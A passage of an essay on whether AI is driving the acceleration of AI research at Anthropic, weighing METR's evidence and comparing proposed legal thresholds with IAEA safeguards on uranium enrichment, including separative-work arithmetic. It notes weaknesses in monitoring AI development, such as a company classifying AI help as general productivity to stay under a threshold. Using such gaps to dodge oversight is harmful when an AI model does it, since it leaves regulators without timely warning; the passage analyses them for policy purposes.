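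The effects of staff and ideas are harder to separate from those of AI. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough could have started Anthropic's acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. A single breakthrough does usually cause a jump followed by a return to the old trend, but the industry's acceleration in 2024 has lasted more than two years and may have come from a human idea, reasoning models. The duration of an acceleration is therefore weak evidence on its own that AI caused it, and METR's stronger evidence is mostly secret.

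The cause of progress can also change while its pace stays the same. In its August risk report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that its models had become a key factor in sustaining it. For example, new staff might raise the pace for a year, and AI might then sustain it as the easy improvements ran out. Benchmark scores would keep rising at the same rate, so a graph of them would not reveal the change.

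Anthropic could answer the question better by withholding its newest model from a random half of its research teams for a month and comparing their results with those of the other half. But developers in METR's second trial kept the tasks where they found AI most valuable out of the experiment, and a company competing with others would have even more reason to avoid working without its newest model.

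Anthropic's policy also doesn't count gains in "general productivity" as effects of automated research. If Claude summarises a researcher's meetings and she spends the saved hour planning experiments, it isn't obvious whether that hour counts. A company that wanted to stay under a legal threshold could classify a lot of AI's help as general productivity.

### Why the law can separate reactor fuel from bomb material

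Uranium enrichment shows that a legal limit can work even when most of the effort needed to exceed it comes before the limit is reached. Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel is typically 3% to 5% uranium-235, and weapons uranium is about 90%. Centrifuges make both by separating uranium into a stream with more uranium-235, called the product, and one with less, called the tails.

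Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If feed of mass F and concentration x_F gives product P at x_P and tails W at x_W, the work is

P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x/(1 − x))

With tails at 0.3%, producing a kilogram of 90% uranium takes about 218 kilograms of natural uranium and 193 units of work. Enriching the natural uranium to 4.5% takes 133 of those units, or about 69%. That step leaves about 21 kilograms and removes the other 197 as tails. Most of the work comes early because the centrifuges have to process so much material.

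The argument against drawing a line between coding and research could also be made about uranium enrichment, where regulators do draw one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear material, treats uranium enriched to 20% or above as a separate category under stricter safeguards. The same centrifuges make reactor fuel and bomb material. Making reactor fuel takes more than two thirds of the work needed to reach bomb material, and reaching 20% takes about 90%.

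The line is useful because the remaining work still takes time. The IAEA's planning figure for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. A plant that can do 10,000 units of enrichment work a year would need about 196 days to make that much from natural uranium, but only 61 days from uranium already enriched to 4.5%. Inspectors who took samples every 30 days would still have at least a month's warning.

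Inspectors can use that month because they measure one physical quantity at known sites. Two competent laboratories measuring the concentration of the same sample will get nearly the same answer. Inspectors also weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for dust. In early 2023 they reported particles enriched to 83.7% at the Fordow plant, far above the 60% Iran had declared. The system gives warning but cannot force a country to comply. Iran had begun enriching to 60% openly in 2021, and after attacks on its plants in June 2025 inspectors could no longer verify its stockpile.

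Research ability has no measure equivalent to uranium concentration. Even the benchmark index behind METR's estimate depends on assumptions about how difficult the tests are. The pace of progress also depends on who uses the model, whereas concentration is a property of the uranium itself. The same weights might double the pace at a company with thousands of researchers and spare chips, but barely change it at a hospital.

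Inspection of AI companies is also weaker than nuclear inspection. Anthropic invited METR in and decided what METR could publish. The IAEA inspects under agreements signed by governments, and facility operators cannot redact a sample's concentration from the inspectors' findings. Model weights are harder to track than uranium, because anyone with access to them can copy them, while uranium has to move through pipes and cylinders that inspectors can count.

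The most serious difference from uranium enrichment is that a better AI model can help build the next one sooner. Enriched uranium does not speed up the centrifuges, so inspectors can calculate how long the last step will take. If AI development keeps accelerating, the time left after crossing a threshold shrinks, while the time needed to detect the crossing stays much the same.
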